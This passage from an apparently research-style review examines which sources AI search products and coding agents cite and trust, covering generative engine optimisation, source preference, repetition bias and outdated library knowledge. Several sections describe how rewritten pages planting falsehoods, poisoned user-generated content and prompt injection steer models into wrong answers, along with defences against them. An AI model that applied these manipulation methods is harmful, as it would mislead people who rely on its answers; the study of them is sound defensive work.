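Website owners' choices also affect which pages a model cites. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that both other products used, and all 21 block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini can use a site's content. Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews, but they also cited blocking sites less often. If the same holds for documentation, models may rely on other people's explanations of a product when its maker blocks AI crawlers.

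Small changes in wording also changed the sources. When the researchers changed "what is" to "what's", spelled out an abbreviation or added a question mark, the weighted similarity for AI Overviews fell from 0.69, the figure for two runs of an identical query, to 0.49. For ordinary search it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Two people with the same question about Git could therefore get answers based on different pages because one typed "what is" and the other typed "what's".

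### What optimisation achieves

Practitioners of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the counterpart of SEO for AI-written answers, try to get models to use or cite their pages, and often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces this figure to the experiment that gave the field its name. Researchers supplied GPT-3.5 with the top five Google results for a question, rewrote one of them, and measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. The rewritten page was always among the five, so the experiment couldn't show whether rewriting helps a search find it.

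Later tests found less benefit from optimising pages for language models. C-SEO Bench found a significant benefit in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area, and in none when the task was answering questions. Moving a page higher in the model's context helped more than most rewrites did. SAGEO Arena included the search step, using 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and 6% less likely to be cited.

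Martinez concludes that relevance to the query and position in the context have the most reliable effects, and that none of the 45 studies shows a lasting effect across different products on whether a search finds a page. So if explainers reach the context more often than manuals, ordinary relevance and SEO are probably the reason.

### Defences against optimised pages

People can also use these techniques to spread false claims. For 247 questions with five web sources each, Zheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite one source per question as a fluent, well-organised page containing a falsehood. An answer scored 100% if it repeated the falsehood outright and 50% if it hedged the falsehood or also gave the truth. The average score across three answering models was 55.7%.

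Three existing safety filters lowered this by at most 3.2 percentage points. Two look for harmful content, which these pages don't contain. The third checks whether the answer agrees with the retrieved passages, which doesn't help when one of those passages contains the falsehood. A small detector that the researchers trained on similar rewrites lowered the score by 26.5 points with almost no loss of answer quality. It also worked on pages that a different model had rewritten.

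Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, study pages rewritten to gain influence through presentation alone, which fact-checking can't catch because the facts stay intact. They train the reranker to put original pages above rewritten ones, and they give the answering model written advice on using sources. The average success rate of seven rewriting methods fell from 50.32% to 6.20%, while the models kept 94.12% of their use of legitimate evidence. The rewrites are hard to tell from good pages, which also typically have statistics, citations and a confident tone.

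Neither defence is likely to catch an ordinary mistaken explainer. Someone who sincerely writes that Git stores only the changes has no reason to invent evidence, so a detector would have to recognise the error itself.

### Pages that anyone can edit

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave research agents 176 questions on subjects such as investing, medicine and consumer products. User-generated pages like Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and YouTube videos made up 17–23% of the URLs that three open agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages kept turning up, and one agent retrieved the same video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

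One edited page can therefore influence many answers, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. Excluding all user-generated pages prevented this but made the reports worse. For software, it would also remove good evidence, since developers often explain their decisions in forums and chats.

A single post can be enough to produce a false answer. Grossman and colleagues recorded an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't taken place yet. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had declared Paul the winner.

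Estimates of how much each product relies on such pages vary widely. The marketing firm BrightEdge, whose figures Pandurangi reports, found that user-generated content made up 17.5% of citations in AI Overviews and 0.5% in ChatGPT. Another firm, Tinuiti, found that Reddit alone made up more than 5% of ChatGPT's citations in January 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *AI citation data shows there is no universal top source for brands*. Reddit's share was 24% on the search product Perplexity and 0.1% on Gemini. Tinuiti used only questions from people who seemed likely to buy something, which may explain part of the difference.

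### Why the citation counts disagree

Marketing firms have published conflicting findings about who controls the sources. Yext, which helps businesses manage their online presence, analysed 6.8 million citations and found that 86% came from sources that brands control, according to Search Engine Land's *AI search relies on brand-controlled sources, not Reddit*. Muck Rack, which sells public-relations software, analysed more than 25 million links and found that 84% went to "earned" media, meaning coverage that a brand neither owns nor pays for. Pandurangi reports that figure and puts the brands' own share at about 16%.

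Yext's 86% consists of 44% from businesses' own websites and 42% from listings, such as a clinic's entry on the health site WebMD. Yext counts listings as brand-controlled because the clinic can manage its entry. Muck Rack's earned media includes journalism, which accounts for 27% of all the links, as well as reviews, forums and institutions. That category would presumably include a page on WebMD.

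Even if every listing were moved to the other category, Yext's figure would still be 44%, far above 16%, so the definitions explain only part of the gap. The questions probably explain some of the rest. Yext simulated consumers in particular places asking about shops, banks, healthcare and restaurants, and a restaurant's own website is the obvious source for its opening hours. Muck Rack covered 17 industries and included Claude, whereas Yext included Perplexity.

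A third firm, Meltwater, put earned and news media at only 39.5% of citations. Half of the citations it counted fell into a catch-all category of corporate sites, blogs and documentation. That category would include both a reference manual and a company's sales blog, so the figure can't be used to compare the two.

Whether documentation counts as a brand's own content also depends on whose brand the firm is studying. Solis's *What It Takes for SaaS Brands to Win in AI Search* covers questions about business software and treats other vendors' pages as external evidence. Those pages make up 25.4% of the external evidence in ChatGPT and 16.1% in Google's AI Mode. This is one of the few counts to mention documentation by name, but it groups vendors' manuals with integration pages and competitors' content.

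### Counts for technical questions

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting which sources models cite for expert questions. They took 400 questions from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose subjects include programming, medicine and law. They put all 11,200 to ten models with web search and analysed 761,495 of the resulting citations. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2%, companies 21.1%, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%.

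A software company's manual probably counts as a company source, along with its advertising. It's less clear which category the manual of a volunteer project such as Git belongs in. The researchers also left out communities whose questions have a single correct answer, which may have removed some of the questions that a reference manual answers best. They could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited addresses. The failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, so the true share of user-generated pages is likely higher.

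Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of the citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. The rate was 8.0% for GPT-5, which took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, and 30.1% for Claude Haiku, which took 31.8% from blogs. Models from the same company had similar citation profiles, and differences between companies explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. That suggests the search system behind a model affects its sources more than the model's ability does. A better model using the same search system might cite mostly the same pages.

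Coding agents can search the web, but they can also read the files in the project they are working on. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that these agents consulted or wrote documentation in 56.7% of the sessions sampled, usually without the user asking. API reference pages accounted for 1.3% of these interactions, while documents intended for agents accounted for 60.5%. An agent that has the source code may need neither reference pages nor explainers, so the low figure for reference pages doesn't mean that agents read explainers instead.

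## How a model chooses between the sources in front of it

Suppose a search puts both the *Pro Git* chapter and an explainer that contradicts it into a model's context. If the model's answer follows the explainer, the cause could be the site's name, the page's wording, its place in the search results or the number of other pages that agree with it. To tell these apart, researchers change one at a time and keep the rest the same.

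### Measuring source preference

Source preference is a model's tendency to favour content because of who it is attributed to, when the content is otherwise equal. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert measured it using invented entities such as people, organisations and buildings. They wrote a table of facts about each one and changed a single fact, such as a nationality or a budget, to get 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. A model can't have learned the right answer in training, and both versions are equally plausible.

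The model first sees the two tables without any sources and has to pick answer A or B. The researchers take the probabilities it gives the two answers and rescale them to add up to 100%. Then they attribute each table to a source, ask again and subtract:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

C is the context without sources and C′ is the same context with them. A positive score means that naming the sources moved the model towards answer A.

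Models often favour whichever table comes first, so the researchers ask each question in both orders and average the scores. Say a model gives "Canadian" a probability of 60% when the table containing that answer comes first and neither table has a source. The probability rises to 74% when the researchers attribute that table to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, for a score of 14 points. With the tables in the opposite order, the probability rises from 42% to 52%, for a score of 10. The model's preference for the registry over the social media user is the average, 12 points. The gap between 60% and 42% comes from position alone, and subtracting the probability without sources in each order keeps it out of the score.

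### Which kinds of source models prefer

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All preferred a fact with a named source to one labelled as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second and individuals last, whether these were named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

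When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 models still produced the same ranking, so the ranking isn't just a product of forcing the models to choose. Most models seldom used the new option, although nothing in the tables without sources could settle the question. Seven gave it a probability below 3%.

The researchers didn't include software documentation, and it's hard to say where it would rank. A large company's manual might count as institutional. Hamano's explanation on the Git mailing list would rank last because it has a person's name on it, even though Hamano maintains Git.

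Models are much worse at separating reliable and unreliable sources of the same kind. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told the model that a news site had given a figure, which was usually wrong, and asked again. The 132 sites were real, and their reliability scores combined several sets of ratings. The amount a model changed its answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Newer and larger models were no better at this, although GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them.

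The models knew something about the sites. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering again, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual scores. Without that step, the models made almost no use of this knowledge. The experiment sets one claim against the model's own earlier answer, so the result may not apply when two documents conflict. If it does, a model might favor an official manual over a forum post but hardly distinguish a careful explainer from a content farm.

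A respected name also makes a false claim more persuasive. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models adopted a wrong answer to a factual question far more often when the prompt credited it to a credible outside source than when the user claimed to believe it. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more authoritative labels, up to the World Health Organization, moved four models towards clearly false claims, but moved them further away when the claims were worded in absolute terms. An outdated manual would presumably gain as much credibility from its official label as a current one.

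A test of whether models recognise authority can end up measuring something close to popularity. *AuthorityBench* (2026) scores more than 10,000 websites with PageRank, which is based on links from other sites. By that standard, a tutorial site with many incoming links could count as more authoritative than the manual it simplifies. *AuthorityBench* also found that models associate ".gov" addresses with higher authority, but hardly any software manuals have such addresses.

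### Familiar names and the subjects they suit

Tests with invented sources show how a model treats a category of source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) studied real names in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. They gave 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content but different sources. The models had to pick the better item in each pair, and the researchers counted how often they chose each source.

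The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was about health, but 19% when it was about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. There were odd exceptions, such as a physics and mathematics journal that ranked above a specialist conference for papers on computational linguistics. If the pattern extends to software, a model could favour Git's own website for questions about Git but not for questions about Python.

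That would require the model to recognise the site. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when researchers identified it by name, but only 53% of the time when they used its handle on X and 51% when they used the address of its X page. The service's own web address didn't cause this problem. Many projects keep their manuals on a hosting company's domain or under an abbreviation, and a model might not connect those pages with the people who wrote the program. Khan and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, where a model trusts an impostor because its name looks like a trusted one.

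Schuster and colleagues found that the source rankings models gave when asked directly often differed from the rankings implied by their choices. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, favoured accounts with fewer followers when asked, but accounts with more followers when choosing between stories. Of 195 comparisons between stated and actual preferences, 139 showed a stated preference that was stronger but in the same direction, and 38 showed the two significantly opposed. A chatbot's statement that it puts official documentation first is therefore weak evidence that it does.

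Source names also affected choices between real articles that differed in content. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 news events, each with three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names, the larger models' choices shifted with the names. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Instructing the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes increased the preference.

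A more specific instruction worked better in another of their experiments, in which models chose a seller for a product. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. This suggests that "use the official manual for questions about behaviour", which none of these studies tested, might have more effect than "don't be biased by the source".

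The origin of the preferences remains unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared less often and ranked high.

### Choosing from real search results

Search results rarely contain the same text under two names. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 12 models under more realistic conditions, as search agents handling 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. Each search returned up to ten results.

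A separate model, which couldn't see the sites' names or addresses, judged which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements. To remove the effect of position, they ran each list repeatedly, rotating it until every item had appeared in every place. They used these comparisons to calculate a score for each site. A score of +10 means that the agent would choose the site's items 10 percentage points more often than an average site's.

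Every model favoured some sites and avoided others in all three areas. The researchers looked more closely at the four most common sites in each area. The median score was +15 for sites a model favoured and −18 for sites it avoided. The models mostly agreed, but they didn't treat similar sites alike. All 12 favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target, another general retailer.

A strong preference could outweigh the user's requirements. Song and colleagues paired items that differed by one requirement and counted the comparisons in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. The medians were:

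| Site offering the worse item | Site offering the better item | Worse item won |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

With neutral sites, where agents had no clear preference for either, they made the wrong choice 19% of the time. Being on an avoided site generally hurt the better item more than being on a favoured site helped the worse one.

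These comparisons do not show whether the agents were reacting to the site's name or to something in the items that the judging model had missed, such as fuller descriptions. Song and colleagues therefore removed all names and addresses from the same lists and then restored them. Restoring them raised the scores of favoured sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. In nine of 11 models, the address alone accounted for more than 80% of the change. These changes are much smaller than the typical scores of +15 and −18. The comparison is rough because those scores cover only the most common sites, but it suggests that much of the apparent preference for a site comes from its content.

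In another test, the researchers took one item from a favoured site and one from an avoided site, and swapped the sites' names. The same text did better under the favoured name for every model in every area. The difference was largest in shopping, where it ranged from 19.2 to 64.7 points. It ranged from 2.5 to 24.1 points for accommodation and from 8.8 to 21.4 for research papers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newer models, it was 27.0 points in shopping, 20.1 for accommodation and 14.1 for research papers.

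Song and colleagues also investigated how such a preference could arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and in 80% of the examples the better product was labelled with the same invented shop's name. When the trained models then compared equally good products, they chose the one from that shop 70.1% to 75.1% of the time. This resembles the earlier experiment with invented newspapers, in which a model learned to favour the group that other texts had supported.

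Missing information can also lead an agent to rely on the name. When a product's description omitted the price, some agents justified choosing a favoured shop by reasoning that its prices are usually low. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the favoured shop's advantage in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points. A search result about Git rarely specifies which version it describes, so an agent might similarly fill that gap with an assumption about the site.

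Choosing an item from a list is more like deciding which page to open than deciding which of two statements to believe. For technical questions, these results are therefore most directly relevant to whether an agent opens the manual.

### Relevance, style and apparent evidence

Sometimes the model sees a passage's text without the name of its source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied this case with models from 2023, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4. They collected real web passages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and left out the web addresses. Each time, the model saw one passage for "yes" and one for "no". A passage's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

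The researchers then edited the passages. When they started a passage with "The following text is about the question" followed by the question itself, its win rate rose substantially, although this added no evidence. Adding scientific references or more information, or making the tone more neutral, had little effect or lowered the win rate. For every model except GPT-4, passages closer in meaning to the question also won more often.

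If today's models behave the same way, an explainer called "Does Git store changes or snapshots?" has an advantage over a manual page that gives the answer under a technical heading. The explainer's title would already have helped it in the search. But Wan and colleagues hid the sites' identities, so we can't tell from their results whether an official name would make up for a less relevant heading.

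Newer models do respond to some signs of credibility. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity. The researchers varied how one of the sources, an analyst, presented its estimate. They measured the analyst's influence as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model stayed with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure.

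When the analyst disagreed with the three other sources and gave no reasons, the models largely ignored the estimate. Adding a plausible description of the method, with supporting statistics, raised Opus 4.5's score to 0.68. Adding technical jargon that didn't suit the problem had almost no effect. So one source can outweigh three others if it appears to explain how it got its answer.

However, the models didn't check whether the explanation was sound. When the researchers replaced the statistics with impossible ones, Opus 4.5 scored 0.67. In one example, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while the analyst put it at 49% with an absurdly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives a score of about 0.86. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better, averaging 0.58 for valid statistics and 0.48 for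 impossible ones. All six models usually found this flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself.

These were business and health estimates, but technical pages contain similar material. The packfile demonstration in *Pro Git*, with its exact byte counts, might persuade a model more than the manual's plain statement that Git does not store diffs. Sault College's exercise might too, even though it doesn't support the college's claim.

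### Repetition

Repetition bias is a model's tendency to favour a statement because it appears more often, even if all the copies come from a single source. It is easily confused with following a majority, since a claim that more sources support usually appears more often. Schuster and colleagues separated the two by setting one government agency against social media users, the pairing in which the models had shown the clearest ranking. They used the preference score with one source and one table on each side as a baseline, and measured how far the score moved from it.

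| Support for the social media version | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, with the table shown twice | 33.9 points |
| Two users, with the table shown once | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points |

When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to preferring it over the government's, whether one user or two had posted it. When it appeared once under two users' names, the models still preferred the government's version. Adding a second user had only a fifth of the effect of adding a second copy from the same user, even though a second person's agreement is at least some evidence.

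Repetition also had a large effect compared with the original preferences. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, preferred the government to social media by 3.4 points, and repetition moved that score by 33.2. The same model preferred the government to an unnamed source by 29.6 points, but repeating the unnamed version moved the score by 45.9, enough to reverse the preference.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence them. These instructions strengthened the preference for the government but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking, and further training worked better.

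The experiment is very different from a normal conversation with a chatbot. The copies were identical tables, and the models had to answer immediately with a single letter. A model that reasons in writing first might notice that it had seen the same table twice. It would find repetition harder to notice in explainers, which usually make the same claim in different words.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how four models respond to paraphrased copies of a document. The questions were again disputed yes-or-no questions, and the passages came from the web, without their URLs. For each question, Naphade gave the model up to ten passages that all opposed its initial answer. The passages were different documents in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other.

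| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by paraphrases of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In every model, paraphrases changed more answers than different documents did. But when an answer changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different documents. In Llama, different documents had more effect when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

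Paraphrases had less of an advantage over different documents when the context supported both answers. Naphade started some contexts with one passage for each answer, then added more passages for one of them. The models changed their answers less often, and different documents now influenced Llama more than paraphrases did. In the smaller models, paraphrases still had more influence in some cases.

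### One manual against ten explainers

None of these studies gives a model one official manual and ten similar explainers that contradict it. Naphade's experiment is the closest, but it leaves out source names, and its questions are controversies that no manual could settle. What follows is therefore a prediction about technical questions, based on results from news, shops and invented people.

If the model answers quickly and sees only the text, it will probably follow the explainers, because they repeat the claim and their headings are likely to match the question better. A recognisable official name would help the manual, but in the experiments with tables, one extra copy was enough to cancel the advantage of a government source. Those experiments used at most two copies, so the effect of ten is unknown, though it is unlikely to be ten times as large. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence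 Integration in Large Language Models*, found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

Including the manual in the context should still help, even when explainers outnumber it, since Naphade found that paraphrases are less persuasive once the model has seen opposing evidence. The manual's position could matter too. Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting that answer came first. A manual placed after ten explainers would be at a disadvantage because of both order and repetition.

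Extra explainers are unlikely to make the answer more accurate. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) tested the effect of giving a model several copies or paraphrases of one document. Correctness barely changed. A one-billion-parameter model improved by about three percentage points, while larger models mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse.

The newest models may be less vulnerable than these results suggest. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two labelled sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt also specified how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability and compare it with each model's answer.

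In one version, the three reports from each source erred independently, so all six should have counted. When Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once, the models' error (the average squared distance from the correct probability) rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces almost exactly that much error, so the models' answers without the instruction had been nearly perfect. In another version, the three reports from each source were pure copies, and the instruction reduced the error of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, by 0.030. This suggests that Haiku had been giving the copies too much weight.

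At least two current models can combine several reports from the same source very accurately when the prompt states how the reports are related. Search results don't usually include that information. Ten explainers may have different authors and web addresses even if all of them reworked the same blog post, and a model would have to infer the shared source from the text.

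## When the documentation contradicts what the model remembers

Even if a search returns only the manual, the model's answer can be wrong, because the manual may conflict with what the model learned in training. This conflict is easiest to study in generated code, since code written from outdated memory often fails when someone runs it, while a wrong explanation of how Git stores files produces no error.

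Suppose a new version of a library (a package of ready-made code) renames a function after a model's training ends. The model's weights still favour the old name, which appears in years of web pages, while the new name appears only in the manual in its context. The weights and the manual both affect the probability of each token the model writes, so the manual makes the new name more likely, but the model may still write the old one.

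When the documentation contradicts what a model remembers, the model may never open the documentation, may read it and write the old call anyway, or may switch to the new function and use it incorrectly.

### What models remember about versions

Early tests found that models often write code for the wrong version of a library. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) examined how often they complete code with deprecated functions, which a library's makers advise against using and may later remove. The rate was 25–38% across eight Python libraries, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GitChameleon is a set of 116 Python problems that each specify a library version. GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of them, even with ten attempts at each, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). The best models reached 48–51% on the successor, GitChameleon 2.0.

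Newer models do better, but they still have more trouble with changed functions. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of three Python libraries. In one task, the models had to fill in a missing function call from a real project that used a known library version. The researchers first showed them only the surrounding code, then added a description of the function with its name removed, and then the version number.

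The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the version number changed some of the models' answers but had no measurable effect on accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged functions, and for most models the gap was widest for the latest versions.

When the models chose the wrong function, they usually chose a real one from the same library, often a common one that works in most versions. They mixed up versions more visibly when they listed a function's parameters from memory. Generally, 6–14% of those parameters belonged to a different version.

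Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools and, in the main experiment, without letting them reason before answering. Reasoning raised the scores of the three models they retested, but the gap still widened at the same rate. They argue that the results matter for agents too, because an agent looks something up only when it detects that it lacks the information. If the old function still runs, nothing prompts the agent to check.

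Some newer benchmarks can't measure how common these failures are, because their makers choose hard tasks. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), for example, describes VersionExec, a test that leaves out every task for which GPT-5.4's unaided code ran under both the old and the new version of the library.

### Putting the manual in the prompt

Ashik and colleagues studied how models behave when they do have the documentation. They collected 270 changes released after December 2023 in Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy. In 45 cases, the developers deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. In 128, they altered an existing function, often by changing a single parameter. The other 97 were new functions.

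The researchers asked 11 models to write a short program demonstrating each change. They chose models trained before the changes came out, so all of them are old by now. They used GPT-4o mini and ten open-weight models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. Some of the recommended replacements were older functions, though, which the models may have known already. Each prompt contained a short description of the change, either alone or with the function's full documentation, including its parameters and usage examples.

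They calculated two rates:

adoption rate = programs that at least partly use the change / all programs

executable rate = programs that run / programs that at least partly use the change

Another model, GPT-5 mini, classified each program by whether it used the change, and its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the programs that used the change, with the exact library version that introduced it. They left the others out of the executable rate because a program can run by calling an unrelated function instead.

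The study's best-known figures, 42.55% and 66.36%, are therefore not shares of all the programs. The last column of the table gives those shares, calculated from the study's counts.

| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate | Used the change and ran, out of all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64% | 42.55% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

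In the last row, the prompt instructed the model to reason before writing and then check its program against a short list of possible errors, such as still containing the removed function or using invented arguments. The model only reread its program and didn't run it, but the check accounted for most of the improvement over documentation alone. Ashik and colleagues describe that improvement as 11.33%, a relative figure; the executable rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points.

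Altered functions were the hardest, with an executable rate of 58.19% when the model had the documentation. Ashik and colleagues suggest that models keep using the old parameters because the function's name hasn't changed. Full documentation sometimes lowered the executable rate for these functions, from 77.69% to 70.16% for GPT-4o mini and from 41.90% to 14.29% for CodeLlama 13B.

One failure involved `unique_values`, a function that NumPy added in June 2024 to return the distinct values in a list of numbers. GPT-4o mini received the description and the documentation, along with the instructions to reason and check its work. It made a list with some repeated numbers and then wrote:

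`unique_values = np.unique(array)`

This code calls `unique`, an older function, and uses the new function's name only as a label for the result. The program would run and print the right numbers, so someone who just wanted the distinct values wouldn't notice a problem. It counts as a failure because the prompt asked for the new function.

GPT-4o mini also made a mistake with `cubature`, a SciPy function for calculating integrals. It chose the right function but set the calculation method to "genz-malek", which doesn't exist. SciPy's method is called "genz-malik".

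Even with the self-check, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed. In 195 of these, the model hadn't used the change. It had completely ignored the change in 42.1% of those cases, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. The other 781 programs used the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and wrong assumptions about the function's behaviour caused 16%. Another 47.9% were unrelated to the change, mostly syntax errors and similar slips.

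When these models had the documentation, they misapplied it about twice as often as they ignored it (roughly 407 cases against 195). Current models make fewer basic programming mistakes and would probably score higher. The study had no comparison with unchanged functions, so it doesn't show how much harm the conflict itself does. For the 97 new functions, the documentation fills a gap in the model's knowledge more than it contradicts what the model remembers.

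### Getting an agent to open the manual

A coding agent can look up the documentation itself, and some software makers have tested whether it does. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a test on Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The tasks required functions too new to be in the model's training data. Vercel doesn't name the model.

| Documentation available to the agent | Tests passed |
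|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A skill it could open | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index in AGENTS.md | 100% |

A skill is a bundle of instructions and documents that an agent can open when it judges them relevant. In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. Vercel put an index of the manual in AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent's software loads at the start of every session, so the agent had the location of each page.

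Vercel credits the result to the model no longer having to decide whether to look something up. But the index also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training, and the evaluation doesn't separate the two effects. The evaluation was also probably small. All of the pass rates are consistent with a set of 19 tests, which would make the difference between 79% and 100% four tests.

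The wording of the instruction also mattered. When Vercel told the agent that it must open the skill, the agent followed the documentation closely but missed a necessary change to the project's settings file. When Vercel told it to explore the project first, it got both right.

Vercel has since built this approach into Next.js, which now installs a copy of the manual for the matching version in each project and adds a notice to AGENTS.md headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know". Vercel has also retired the skills it previously used to teach agents about the framework.

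Google had more success with a skill that describes its current models and software packages and links to the documentation. Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) reports that the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 28.2% to 96.6% on 117 prompts asking for code that works with Gemini. The older Gemini 2.5 models improved much less.

In this test, a response failed only if it used one of Google's old packages, so the result doesn't show whether the code worked. It is closer to Ashik and colleagues' adoption rate than to their executable rate. Schmid and McDonald gave the models the standard instructions from Google's coding agent, which may have made the models more likely to open the skill than Vercel's agent was.

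Researchers without a product to promote have also found that agents skip documentation. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks along with a library's source code and manual. GPT-5.6 Luna, when asked only to use the library and write little code, did not open the library's files in 24% of attempts, and in another 24% it only listed the files or checked the version number. It skipped the files only for well-known libraries, such as the data analysis tool pandas, and usually wrote the calls from memory.

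Agents that did search the files mostly looked for function names they expected to find. In one task, an agent needed stemming, which lets a search for "run" also find "running". It searched for the word "Stemmer" but kept only the first 100 lines of results, which left out the relevant part. The agent concluded that the library had no stemming feature, and it scored 0. In six attempts with more reasoning, agents found the feature and scored between 79 and 96.

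Luna almost never skipped the files when a longer prompt told it to read the documentation first. Its programs became simpler, but they passed slightly fewer tests, 84.5% instead of 85.9%. Reading the documentation may do little for correctness when the model already remembers the library well. The tasks were also possible without the library, and the researchers hadn't chosen functions that contradicted the model's memory.

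Agents don't usually consult documentation after an error either. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* examines 2,034 failures in real coding sessions. The agents first responded by reading code in 31.0% of cases, retrying the same action in 19.9% and reading documentation in 5.4%. These figures include documents in the project but not any that agents read on websites.

Adding documentation to a project doesn't always help. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that project instruction files made tasks more expensive without significantly changing how often four coding agents succeeded. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that descriptions helped only when they gave information the code didn't show, such as what the programmer intended. That fits Vercel's large improvement, since the functions in its test were new to the model.

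### Documentation that looks like an attack

Some documentation includes a notice that the model's knowledge is out of date, so that the model will accept corrections to what it remembers. Attackers could write the same notice in a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or file to take control of a model that reads it.

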